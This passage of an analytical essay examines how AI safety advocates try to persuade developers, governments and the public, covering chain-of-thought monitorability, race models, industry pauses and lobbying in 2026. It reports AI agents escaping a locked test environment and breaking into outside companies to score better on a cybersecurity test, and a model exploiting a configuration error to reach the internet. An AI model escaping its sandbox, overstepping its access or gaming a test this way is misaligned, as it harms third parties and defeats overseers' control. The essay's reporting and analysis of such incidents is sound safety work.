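Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible, and that monitoring would get harder for reasons that did not depend on architecture. Tomek Korbak, one of the appeal's two lead authors, had by then moved to OpenAI. He also attributed Astra's decline to more intelligent models, but said he was "deeply worried" about losing the reasoning because nothing could yet replace it.

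Two months later, Pachocki, Korbak and 13 others published the research behind this view in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). The study measures readability indirectly, by testing how well models do without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write when they do reason. Models that predict text better need less written reasoning, and so do models with some of the newer architectures. Both more reinforcement learning and training on text that other models wrote can increase control over the reasoning. The researchers concluded that models will become harder to monitor as developers make them more intelligent. Because architecture is only one cause, avoiding recurrent depth would slow the loss of monitorability but not stop it.

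This changes both sides of the adoption rule. The cost of keeping the reasoning readable rises because the unreadable alternatives get better, and readable reasoning removes less risk because more of the important thinking happens out of sight. Suppose the cost starts at 3 and the design removes one unit of risk, so that eight of the ten imaginary developers adopt it. If the cost doubles to 6 and the risk removed falls by half, a developer needs a weight of 12 to adopt the design, and nobody does. Persuaders would have to make developers care more each year to keep the same number of adopters.

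#### How much the appeal changed

According to Pachocki, OpenAI had worked to preserve readable reasoning since its first reasoning models. If so, the practice began at least ten months before the appeal, so the appeal cannot have caused it. Pachocki also co-wrote the appeal, so it is hard to say who was persuading whom. At OpenAI, at least, the appeal mostly described what researchers already believed.

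The appeal probably had more effect on measurement. OpenAI published the tests and results that the appeal requested, so outsiders could learn from the company itself that Astra was harder to monitor. But OpenAI's researchers might well have published them anyway, since they were already studying the subject. One company's system cards are also a poor guide to what its competitors did.

The appeal may also have helped to create a norm that critics could use. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report about recurrent depth was true, the company seemed to be breaking "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". The appeal was only a request that developers think before taking that step, and it set no red line. Pachocki gave a public explanation within days of the criticism, and the study followed within ten weeks, although OpenAI may have planned it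 already. OpenAI did not withdraw the architecture.

Events also helped persuade developers. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators relied on the agents' written reasoning to work out what had happened. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led one of the investigations, said the inquiry would have been greatly undermined without it. Developers who want to know why their own agents attacked another company have a practical reason to keep the agents' reasoning readable, whatever they think of arguments about extinction. This practical use is the closest thing readable reasoning has to the commercial value that made companies adopt RLHF.

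Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and Mikita Balesni, the appeal's lead authors, and Jasmine Wang, a co-author. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that they had been raising concerns about the models' reasoning and about the Hugging Face attack. Korbak said that the only reason the company gave him was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluation group investigating the attack, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information and that the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but either way the company lost three people who understood the technical question and wanted the safer design, and their former colleagues may now be more cautious about arguing for it.

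Webtekno's *İşten Çıkarılan 3 OpenAI Araştırmacısından Kritik Çağrı*, a Turkish news report, describes a public call by three dismissed OpenAI researchers to protect and improve the monitoring of models' reasoning, and notes that OpenAI also wants that work to continue. The two sides agree much less on how much performance or computing a company should give up for it, and the researchers' appeal did not specify an amount.

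Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had also signed the appeal, asked Pachocki in September to lead work on an industry-wide standard. He argued that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and he thought the standard would need careful technical specifications as well as political will. In the example of the two developers, this agreement lowers the cost of adoption from 12 to 6. A legal requirement would have the same effect on rivals without their consent. But before anyone can write either, someone has to do the technical work of deciding how much unreadable reasoning is too much and how to test for it.

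Outside checks could help make OpenAI's undefined limit more concrete. On 16 November 2026 the company signed agreements with four independent assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months. Among other claims, they will examine whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind any attempt by a model to subvert its developers. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that they will get less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. If Apollo finds that a model's reasoning no longer gives reliable warning, OpenAI will have to decide what it is willing to give up to make it reliable again.

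## Persuading developers to slow down or stop

A developer can slow down without having a safer design ready. In the notation used earlier, slowing down delays D, the year somebody finishes a dangerous AI, but leaves other people to do the work that determines S, the year a safe design becomes available. Eliezer Yudkowsky complained in 2011 that persuasion only gains time. How much time it gains depends mostly on which developers stop.

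### What a year is worth by itself

Suppose a one-year delay has no effect on whether AI turns out safe. If AI was going to kill everyone, about 8 billion people get another year of life. If it was going to turn out well, the benefits arrive a year later, and some people die waiting. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, feels this harm of delay personally because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

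A rough calculation can compare the years of life that a one-year bare delay would gain and lose. Let p be the probability of disaster. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that a good AI would save half of them and give each ten more years. The delay then gains p × 8 billion years of life and loses (1 − p) × 300 million, so it breaks even at a p of about 3.6%. If each person saved would live another forty years, it breaks even at about 13%. The inputs are guesses, but the calculation shows why people who disagree only about p can also disagree about a bare delay. By this calculation, the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project, who put the risk at 0.12%, should oppose one, and the concerned group, who put it at 20%, should want one.

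If people use the year to lower the risk by a single percentage point, they save 80 million people in expectation. At forty years each, that is 3.2 billion years of life, more than would be lost by waiting on either assumption. So the case for delay rests mainly on what happens during it. *Reshaping the AI Industry*, a forum post, argues for delay as a goal both because somebody might solve the problem on any extra day and because each extra day is one on which the world hasn't ended.

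### How long the others take

Suppose N projects are trying to build the dangerous AI, and each has the same small chance r of finishing in any given year, however long it has been going. The chance that one of them finishes is then about N × r a year, and the expected wait for the first is 1 / (N × r). If a share q of the projects drops out, (1 − q) × N remain, so the expected wait becomes

1 / ((1 − q) × N × r),

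which is 1 / (1 − q) times as long as before.

| Share of projects that drop out | Wait multiplied by | Expected wait, if it was 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 11.1 years |
| 30% | 1.43 | 14.3 years |
| 50% | 2 | 20 years |
| 80% | 5 | 50 years |
| 90% | 10 | 100 years |

The returns to persuasion rise steeply as more projects leave. The first 10% of projects to leave add about a year of delay, while going from 80% to 90% adds fifty years. The 2011 proposal hoped to convince 30% of researchers, which would add a little over four years if all of them quit and nobody replaced them. That assumption is generous, because companies replace engineers who leave.

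The formula also wrongly treats all projects alike. *Reshaping the AI Industry* points out that the best researchers are orders of magnitude more productive than the median one, and that a few companies and states fund most of the progress and control most of the computing power. It concludes that doubling the time left requires convincing only a few people, not half the world.

The formula can be far off when a few projects are well ahead. Suppose thirty projects have fixed finishing dates instead of equal chances. Three leaders will finish in 5, 5½ and 6 years, and the earliest of the others in 8. If the three leaders (10% of the projects) stop, the wait for the first project to finish grows by three years, while the formula predicts about half a year. If the other 27 stop, the wait doesn't grow at all, while the formula predicts 45 years. If only the front-runner stops, the wait grows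 by six months, the length of its lead.

Openly released models limit how much closed developers can delay AI progress by pausing together. Anyone can download such a model and train it further, so if the best open models are six months behind the closed ones, somebody else would catch up about six months into a pause. People who follow the gap disagree about its size. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), American companies and policymakers fear that Chinese open models are closing it. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks China is so far behind that the West could slow down without losing its lead.

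A leader's pause may gain more time than the length of its lead, because followers learn from leaders, partly by training their own models on the leaders' output (distillation). When a leader stops releasing models, followers have less to learn from and slow down too.

### When rivals cut safety to win

Slowing down can also change how carefully the winner builds. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams. Each team has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 1, a team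 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take the case in which no team knows how able anybody is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e to it, so the gain is ε × s × e/μ. The cost is the extra chance of disaster if it would have won anyway, which is ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the two are equal, at

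s = μ / (e × n),

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. With more rivals, or more hatred between them, everyone is less careful.

When every team can see every other team's ability, the best team always wins, and its safety equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, e. A team with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1 chooses a safety of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. The table gives the risk calculated from the paper's formulas when μ is 2, meaning that the range of ability is twice what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

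| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less rivalry makes the race safer in every row. Ignorance of the teams' abilities does too, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Knowing that a rival is close gives a team a strong reason to skimp on precautions, a reason that a team without this knowledge lacks. When both ability and enmity matter little, public knowledge can be safer than private, but having no knowledge is never less safe than either. They add that secrecy can hinder the trust that teams need to reach an agreement. Their model covers openness about ability but not the kind that lets outsiders check a rival's precautions.

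It matters which team a persuader gets to drop out. Suppose three teams have abilities of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.65, with an enmity of 1. The leader's safety is 0.3. If the second team quits, the leader's margin over its nearest rival grows and its safety rises to 0.35. If the leader quits instead, the second team wins by 0.05 and takes almost no precautions. Removing the leader can therefore delay a disaster but make it more likely, unless the other two teams also stop.

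All the teams in this model know the exact odds of disaster and cut corners anyway, so telling them that AI is dangerous would change nothing. Real developers may well underestimate the danger, so persuasion could help more than it does in the model. But a developer who is already persuaded can still be stuck in the race. Having fewer rivals, or less reason to fear them, would help such a developer.

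### Two earlier attempts

In 2012 the Singularity Institute was studying cases of scientists who tried to hold back work they thought dangerous, hoping to learn what makes researchers act on their worries. *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers* (2012) lists some of these cases. Joseph Rotblat resigned from the Manhattan Project before the war ended because he was worried about what nuclear weapons would do, and the project finished the bomb without him. Paul Berg, a biochemist, joined a moratorium on recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another.

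The closest precedent for persuading AI developers to slow down began with Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York. Early in 1939 he realised that if a splitting uranium nucleus released enough neutrons to split others, a bomb might be possible, and that German physicists might build it. He asked Enrico Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to keep their measurements secret. Fermi reluctantly agreed. Joliot-Curie's group published that spring, and the Americans then published too, because there was no longer a secret to keep.

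Szilard had more success in 1940, after the war had started. Fermi's group withheld its finding that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, and American journals began to hold back papers on uranium. Physicists in Germany measured graphite themselves, got a much worse result, and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. How much the missing American paper mattered is still disputed. The secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that American papers on fission had stopped and wrote to Stalin that the United States was probably working on a bomb. Szilard did not want everybody to stop, and in the summer of 1939 he had helped write the letter, signed by Einstein, that urged President Roosevelt to take an interest in uranium.

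The DNA moratorium went more smoothly. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as inserting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the moratorium with rules that matched precautions to risk, and most of the work went ahead.

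The people who asked for the moratorium led the field, and they asked only for a pause on a narrow set of experiments, so researchers had plenty of other work to do. No army was waiting for the results. Most important, the seven-month pause was long enough, because safety cabinets and weakened strains of bacteria were already within reach and S was only months away. Szilard faced a war and at least one unwilling group, and more time would not have produced a method for making a bomb safe. In 2026, leading AI scientists are asking for restraint, as in 1974, but the rivalry between developers is closer to that of 1939, and nobody can say how far away S is.

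### Promises to pause later

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No major developer paused. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. In his view, the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to any significant degree, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like doing psychology experiments on bacteria.

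Asking developers to promise safeguards in advance had more success at first. From 2023 on, several developers published scaling policies, which set out which dangerous abilities would trigger which safeguards. Anthropic's policy included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It is much easier to persuade a company to make such a promise than to pause, because the company gives up nothing on the day it makes the promise.

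Anthropic withdrew the pledge in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new condition makes sense in a race, since a company without a lead gains almost no time by stopping. But it also frees Anthropic from the promise in close races, where the danger is greatest. The episode is evidence against relying on promises that a company can revise by itself. It is weaker evidence against persuasion in general, since a pledge that depended on rivals making the same one might have survived.

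### What the summer of 2026 changed

Seven months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, its chief executive was calling for the whole industry to slow down. Several things had happened in between, and it is possible to tell roughly which of them persuaded him.

On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. Its reasons were that its model Claude now wrote more than 80% of its code, and that AI might soon build its own successors without much human oversight. The call came before any attack had taken place, and it is the best evidence that argument, together with the company's own measurements, had already persuaded some of the people in charge.

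On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score better on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training.

A week later, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they included senior executives and wanted the American government's help in building the tools to slow AI down if that ever became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Zvi emphasises in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the*, and they acknowledged that no company could slow down alone because of "intense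 competitive pressure". The break-in probably made it easier for them to sign something they already believed, since so many people are unlikely to have formed that view in a week.

Amodei's essay followed in September. He had changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and because the Hugging Face attack showed a swarm of agents pursuing a goal nobody had set them. He worried that in six to twelve months a swarm like that could take over much of the internet. He also answered the question he thought had caused the 2023 letter to fail. He called today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how alignment goes wrong, and said that studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Yudkowsky and colleagues had predicted in 2010 that safety research would get easier in this way.

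He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* notes that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within 48 hours.

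#### The pauses

The pauses that did happen were responses to the incidents. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that after the attack it stopped, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it responded by stopping outside cyber evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks.

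OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days. The company blocked internet access, had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

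OpenAI's two pauses of known length total 25 days, about 7% of a year. Amodei was asking for 15 to 30 times as long. The pauses presumably delayed D by less than 25 days, since other work at OpenAI continued and so did its competitors' work. Prior persuasion deserves little credit for the pauses themselves, because a company whose software is attacking other companies would stop to fix it even if nobody there had heard of existential risk.

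Persuasion deserves more credit for what people concluded from the attack. Executives and researchers treated it as a sign of what a more capable system might do, though a security team could have treated it as a flaw to fix. They called for the whole industry to slow down, which makes sense only to somebody who already knows the argument about misaligned goals. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project had said that a demonstration in a real system would move them more than theory. The 2026 attack was an accidental demonstration, and people used the theory to interpret it.

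The concessions that argument won directly were easier for the companies to accept than a pause, and even those have shrunk a little. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi complains that Anthropic, like OpenAI, gives its evaluators less access than it promised, and he attributes the shortfall to trade secrets.

### Why agreement has not become a slowdown

Most heads of the leading companies now say they want a slower pace, yet the pace has barely changed. The racing model predicts this while each of them still fears the others. An agreement between them would remove some of the fear, but competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break competition law. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government help, and his plan includes a waiver.

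Mark Zuckerberg did not join the others. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. His position is coherent, since each company can hold back a model it thinks is unsafe, but such delays don't help with dangers that a company discovers only after launch or that come from the speed of the race.

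President Trump refused more bluntly. Within three days of the essay, he had called the fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said. This treats a rival's success as about as bad as any outcome could be, which is very high enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' sense.

Developers can more easily refuse to slow down when they distrust whoever is asking. If the leading developer proposes that everyone slow down, its rivals have reason to wonder whether it would benefit most. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote his essay, and some readers took it for marketing. In 2012 a commenter on the Singularity Institute's plans remarked that organisations are more likely to take advice from their customers than from their competitors. A safety researcher with no stake in any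 of the companies doesn't have this problem, but also has less access to the people who make the decisions.

Individual researchers can influence developers through their choice of employer, which requires no treaty or waiver. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that he asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he says, once a few have done so, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own strategy, and Zvi suspects that some candidates name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. But a candidate can do it in one email, and it appeals to a rival's own interest in hiring. It has presumably worked best for practices that require a smaller sacrifice than months of progress.

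Amodei admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Zvi thinks this is not worth it because he believes the best practices on offer are still far from adequate.

### Would everybody stopping be a good thing?

In the follow-up, published in November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. He promised that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He wants a slower pace that would not halt training, and he now looks to legislation for most of the slowdown.

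Amodei's first reason for not pausing no longer applies if China stops too. Zvi takes him to be objecting to a pause by America or Anthropic alone, and wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. Zvi suspects he would not. The answer affects how to persuade a developer. One who would pause only if the others did needs an agreement and a way to check it, while one who would refuse even then, believing that the benefits are too great or that safety is manageable, still needs convincing about the risk. In September Amodei had set out four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause, so he had at least left room for the idea.

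Verifying that developers have slowed down is harder than getting them to agree to it. The New Indian Express compares the problem with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance, but not underground, where they couldn't. From the outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the companies could tell the difference, which makes them more useful than they seem, but nobody has proposed placing American evaluators in Chinese laboratories or Chinese evaluators in American ones.

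#### China, and the talks due by November

The same article describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute of a race between two players, one ahead of the other. Depending on the size of the gap, the prize for winning and the harm from losing control, both may pause, both may race, or both may prefer to pause but fear being cheated. In a fourth outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up. The article argues that Amodei's essay is written for Subversion and tries to solve it by keeping advanced chips out of China. In the model, however, Subversion ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and cutting its supply of chips doesn't have that effect. If that is right, persuading people in China that loss of control is a real danger would do more for a slowdown than export controls. This conclusion comes from a simple model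 in a preprint and depends on the model's assumptions.

China's first response to the essay was hostile. Alberto quotes the state newspaper Global Times, which saw it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and shut China out of AI governance. Even so, when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later in September, they agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The next round was due in November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought the modest results in September might be close to the most that US-China relations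 allowed.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, announced the agreement and added that American companies had to keep their lead. His government had tightened the restrictions on chips again three days before the meeting. Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that Trump, in a speech on the same trip, described the technology as almost entirely positive and said that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of it. The details of the incident channel were still to be settled.

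None of this slows AI development. But the incident channel may matter more to slowing it than the summit's other results, because it could carry the kind of evidence that changed minds in San Francisco. A Chinese official has little reason to believe an American company that says AI is dangerous and wants everyone to slow down. A detailed record of what OpenAI's agents did, which Chinese researchers could check, would be harder to dismiss, and preparing one takes people who understand the systems. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the main unfinished business is tariffs.

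## Persuading officials and the public to require safety

A law can bind a developer that no argument has moved. In the adoption rule, w × r + v ≥ c, an enforceable requirement adds a penalty for refusing. If F is the fine multiplied by the chance that the regulator catches the company, the condition becomes

w × r + v + F ≥ c.

In the earlier example of ten imaginary developers, the design costs 6, removes one unit of risk and has no commercial value. Persuading every developer to care a little more added one adopter. With an F of 5, all ten adopt the design, including the developer with a weight of 1. A law also lowers c, as an agreement between rivals would.

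The drawback of this approach is that more steps have to succeed. Somebody has to convince enough officials, the officials have to agree on a rule and enforce it, and the rule has to require something that lowers the risk.

### From private persuasion to public campaigns

For years most people in AI safety deliberately avoided the public. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes them working privately with researchers, executives and officials they already knew, partly because public attention might start a race to build the AI they feared. The worry had some basis, since Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014, helped to motivate the founding of OpenAI. But the case for keeping quiet weakened once the race had started anyway, and by then industry lobbyists and populist politicians were speaking to the public instead.

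MIRI changed its strategy the most. It had given up movement-building for technical research in 2013, but MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that broad public communication and policy change were now its top priority. MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier development for a very long time. In the earlier notation, it had concluded that S would come too late and that the remaining hope was to move D.

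MIRI's communications strategy is deliberately blunt. Advisers told it to be diplomatic and save up its credibility. MIRI replied that many organisations already do this, that their staff often agree with MIRI in private, and that only the full message could motivate measures as drastic as a worldwide shutdown. Its main audience is policymakers and their staff, followed by the people they consult and the general public. MIRI still wants to reach technical readers, because they are the hardest to sway with charisma and the best able to hold it to a high standard.

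As part of the strategy, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a short book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It reached the *New York Times* bestseller list, Soares toured with it, and in February 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders met the two at MIRI's office. Sanders has spent his career opposing unaccountable billionaires, so he may have needed little persuading. The closest thing to a measurement of the book's effect on beliefs comes from Soares's Harvard evening, where the audience already put the risk at about 50%. The book probably made the subject easier to raise with a politician, but nobody can say by how much, and MIRI can't repeat the success by spending more on it.

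### Researchers and advocates

People who agree that laws are needed disagree about who should work on them. In May 2025 a Washington lobbyist who writes as Mass_Driver used organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles to count the people working on AI governance in the United States. He or she found 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and concluded that the field produces far more ideas than it can bring to people with the power to use them.

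The argument for persuasion is that AI policy research mostly helps by making advocates more effective, so its value depends on how many advocates there are. Many governance papers are also several steps from a law. A general paper on types of risk might help somebody comment on a proposal, which might help somebody else draft a bill, which an advocate might then show to a legislator. The paper has no effect if any of these people is missing.

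As a simple model, suppose that the combined effect of A advocates and R researchers on the law is A × Rᵇ, where b measures how much research helps each advocate. For a fixed number of people, the effect is greatest when R / A = b. If b is one half, two thirds of the field should be advocates, and moving from the 2025 split to that one would double the effect. The 2025 split would be best only if b were about 3.6, which means that doubling the amount of research would make each advocate twelve times as effective. That seems implausible, so in this model the field has too few advocates.

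The model's weak point is its assumption that research has an effect only through advocates, when some governance research reaches companies or officials directly. The count is also based on job titles, but Mass_Driver allowed for this. If every researcher spends a tenth of their time on advocacy, at half a professional's effectiveness, the ratio is still nearly three to one. Mass_Driver had a stake in the answer, as a member of a small lobbying group that most of the field's donors had declined to fund.

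One reader replied that good research can persuade people who have more influence than many advocates. The reader gave the example of Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and now warns of AI's dangers, and suggested that high-quality research might persuade someone of similar standing. The reader also pointed to *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, which drew on a large amount of research and which the American vice president had read.

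Mass_Driver answered that famous supporters have diminishing returns. The first computer scientist of Bengio's stature transforms the debate, the third is helpful, and the tenth is "mostly just a statistic in a survey". Anyone who wants to win over the next Bengio should list candidates, find out what they are unsure about, and talk to them. Mass_Driver regarded *AI 2027* itself as advocacy, because it tells a story officials can imagine themselves in and leaves the supporting research to separate pages.

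The point about diminishing returns seems right for journalists and legislators, who mainly want to know whether serious people are worried. It is less convincing when a scientist does more than lend their name, as Bengio has done in Europe. The reader's case is also incomplete, because Bengio had known the arguments for years and says that ChatGPT made him reconsider.

Mass_Driver's count left out people working on technical alignment. Even if the argument is correct, it shows that governance researchers should become advocates but doesn't establish whether interpretability researchers should.

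### What briefing lawmakers has achieved

The best measurements of advocacy come from ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its staff write to legislators they have never met, brief them on the risk of extinction, and ask them to sign a statement. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes 140 of these first meetings in Britain. Like Mass_Driver in Washington, she found that most of the work was explaining the basics. Parliamentarians were very surprised to hear that AI systems that deceive their users were not programmed to do so.

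Early on, MPs and their staff said nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, this took sixteen months, more than 160 meetings and about three full-time staff, and 48.5% of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. Its writers belong to a volunteer group that works with ControlAI, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest.

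Three people worked for sixteen months, or four person-years. At $100,000 per person-year, the figure in the 2011 post, each signature cost about $3,200. Meetings probably account for fewer than 80 of the 125 signatures, since 48.5% of 160 is about 78. The rest signed by email or before a meeting began.

ControlAI expected support to spread by itself once enough people had signed. García Martínez says it did after the first 40 or 50, but the signature totals don't show accelerating growth. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026) gives more than 110 signatures by the end of January 2026, or about eight a month. The next three months added at most 15, and at the end of July, Fortune (2026) was still reporting "more than 125". The slowdown may be because staff sensibly moved on to getting more out of existing supporters.

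The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it at or near the top for speed. That ranking includes members of the House of Lords and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Only about 47 of the 125 legislators counted sit in the House of Commons, and counting MPs alone changes the result.

| Campaign | MPs who signed | Time | MPs per year | Result |
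|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | about 47 | 16 months | 35 | amendment proposed |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 | bill not passed |
| People's Pledge (referendum on the EU) | 87 | 12 months | 87 | helped to bring about the referendum |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | Climate Change Act 2008 |

ControlAI recruited MPs about as fast as Zero Hour, and more slowly than the People's Pledge and Big Ask, the two campaigns that got what they wanted. The comparison is a little unfair to ControlAI, which had an unfamiliar subject and no contacts. The People's Pledge started with 61% of the public on its side, and Big Ask's MPs signed a parliamentary motion, which commits them to very little. But judging by the table, winning seems to have required existing public support or, in Big Ask's case, some 200,000 people writing to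 their MPs and a coalition of more than a hundred organisations.

Signing ControlAI's statement doesn't commit an MP to a ban. The statement says that leading scientists and company heads have called preventing extinction from AI a priority and that superintelligent systems would compromise security, and it asks the government to keep its promise to regulate the most powerful AI. Public statements and debates have been fewer than signatures. In ControlAI's plan for growth, *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour count 21 occasions when a British lawmaker they had briefed spoke or wrote publicly about extinction or preventing superintelligence. There have been two debates in the House of Lords.

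In March 2026 eleven MPs from three parties proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. If it became law, it would do more than any of the statements, but the Commons had not considered it by early May.

The same assessment found that ministers had at least 530 AI-related meetings with companies or their allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Ministers meet companies for many ordinary reasons, and ControlAI had chosen to concentrate on backbenchers. But ministers introduce most of the laws that pass in Britain, and they were hearing almost entirely from the industry.

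### What public campaigns cost

Emails from voters take a campaign less effort than meetings, but each one achieves much less. ControlAI's British supporters sent more than 10,000 emails to their representatives, which brought in an estimated five to ten signatures. That is one signature per 1,000 to 2,000 emails, compared with one for every two meetings. Emails may also make MPs more willing to accept a meeting, an effect not included in this figure. Street protest is on a smaller scale still. A march on Anthropic's office in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a halt in development, needs at least £100,000 a year, according to a reader of *One year of PauseAI UK*.

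Miotti and colleagues want to work on a much larger scale. With $50 million a year, they would hire about 18 people to brief Congress, match their British effort in the other G7 countries, and spend about $16 million on advertising. On their most cautious estimate, the advertising would buy about 800 million views in the United States. That is enough to show the messages thirty times each to a tenth of American adults, at roughly 60 cents a person. A marketing rule of thumb is that people need seven to ten views to remember a message. But getting people to remember a message is much easier than getting them to vote on it, and the persuasion experiments found that almost all the change in opinion had disappeared within a year.

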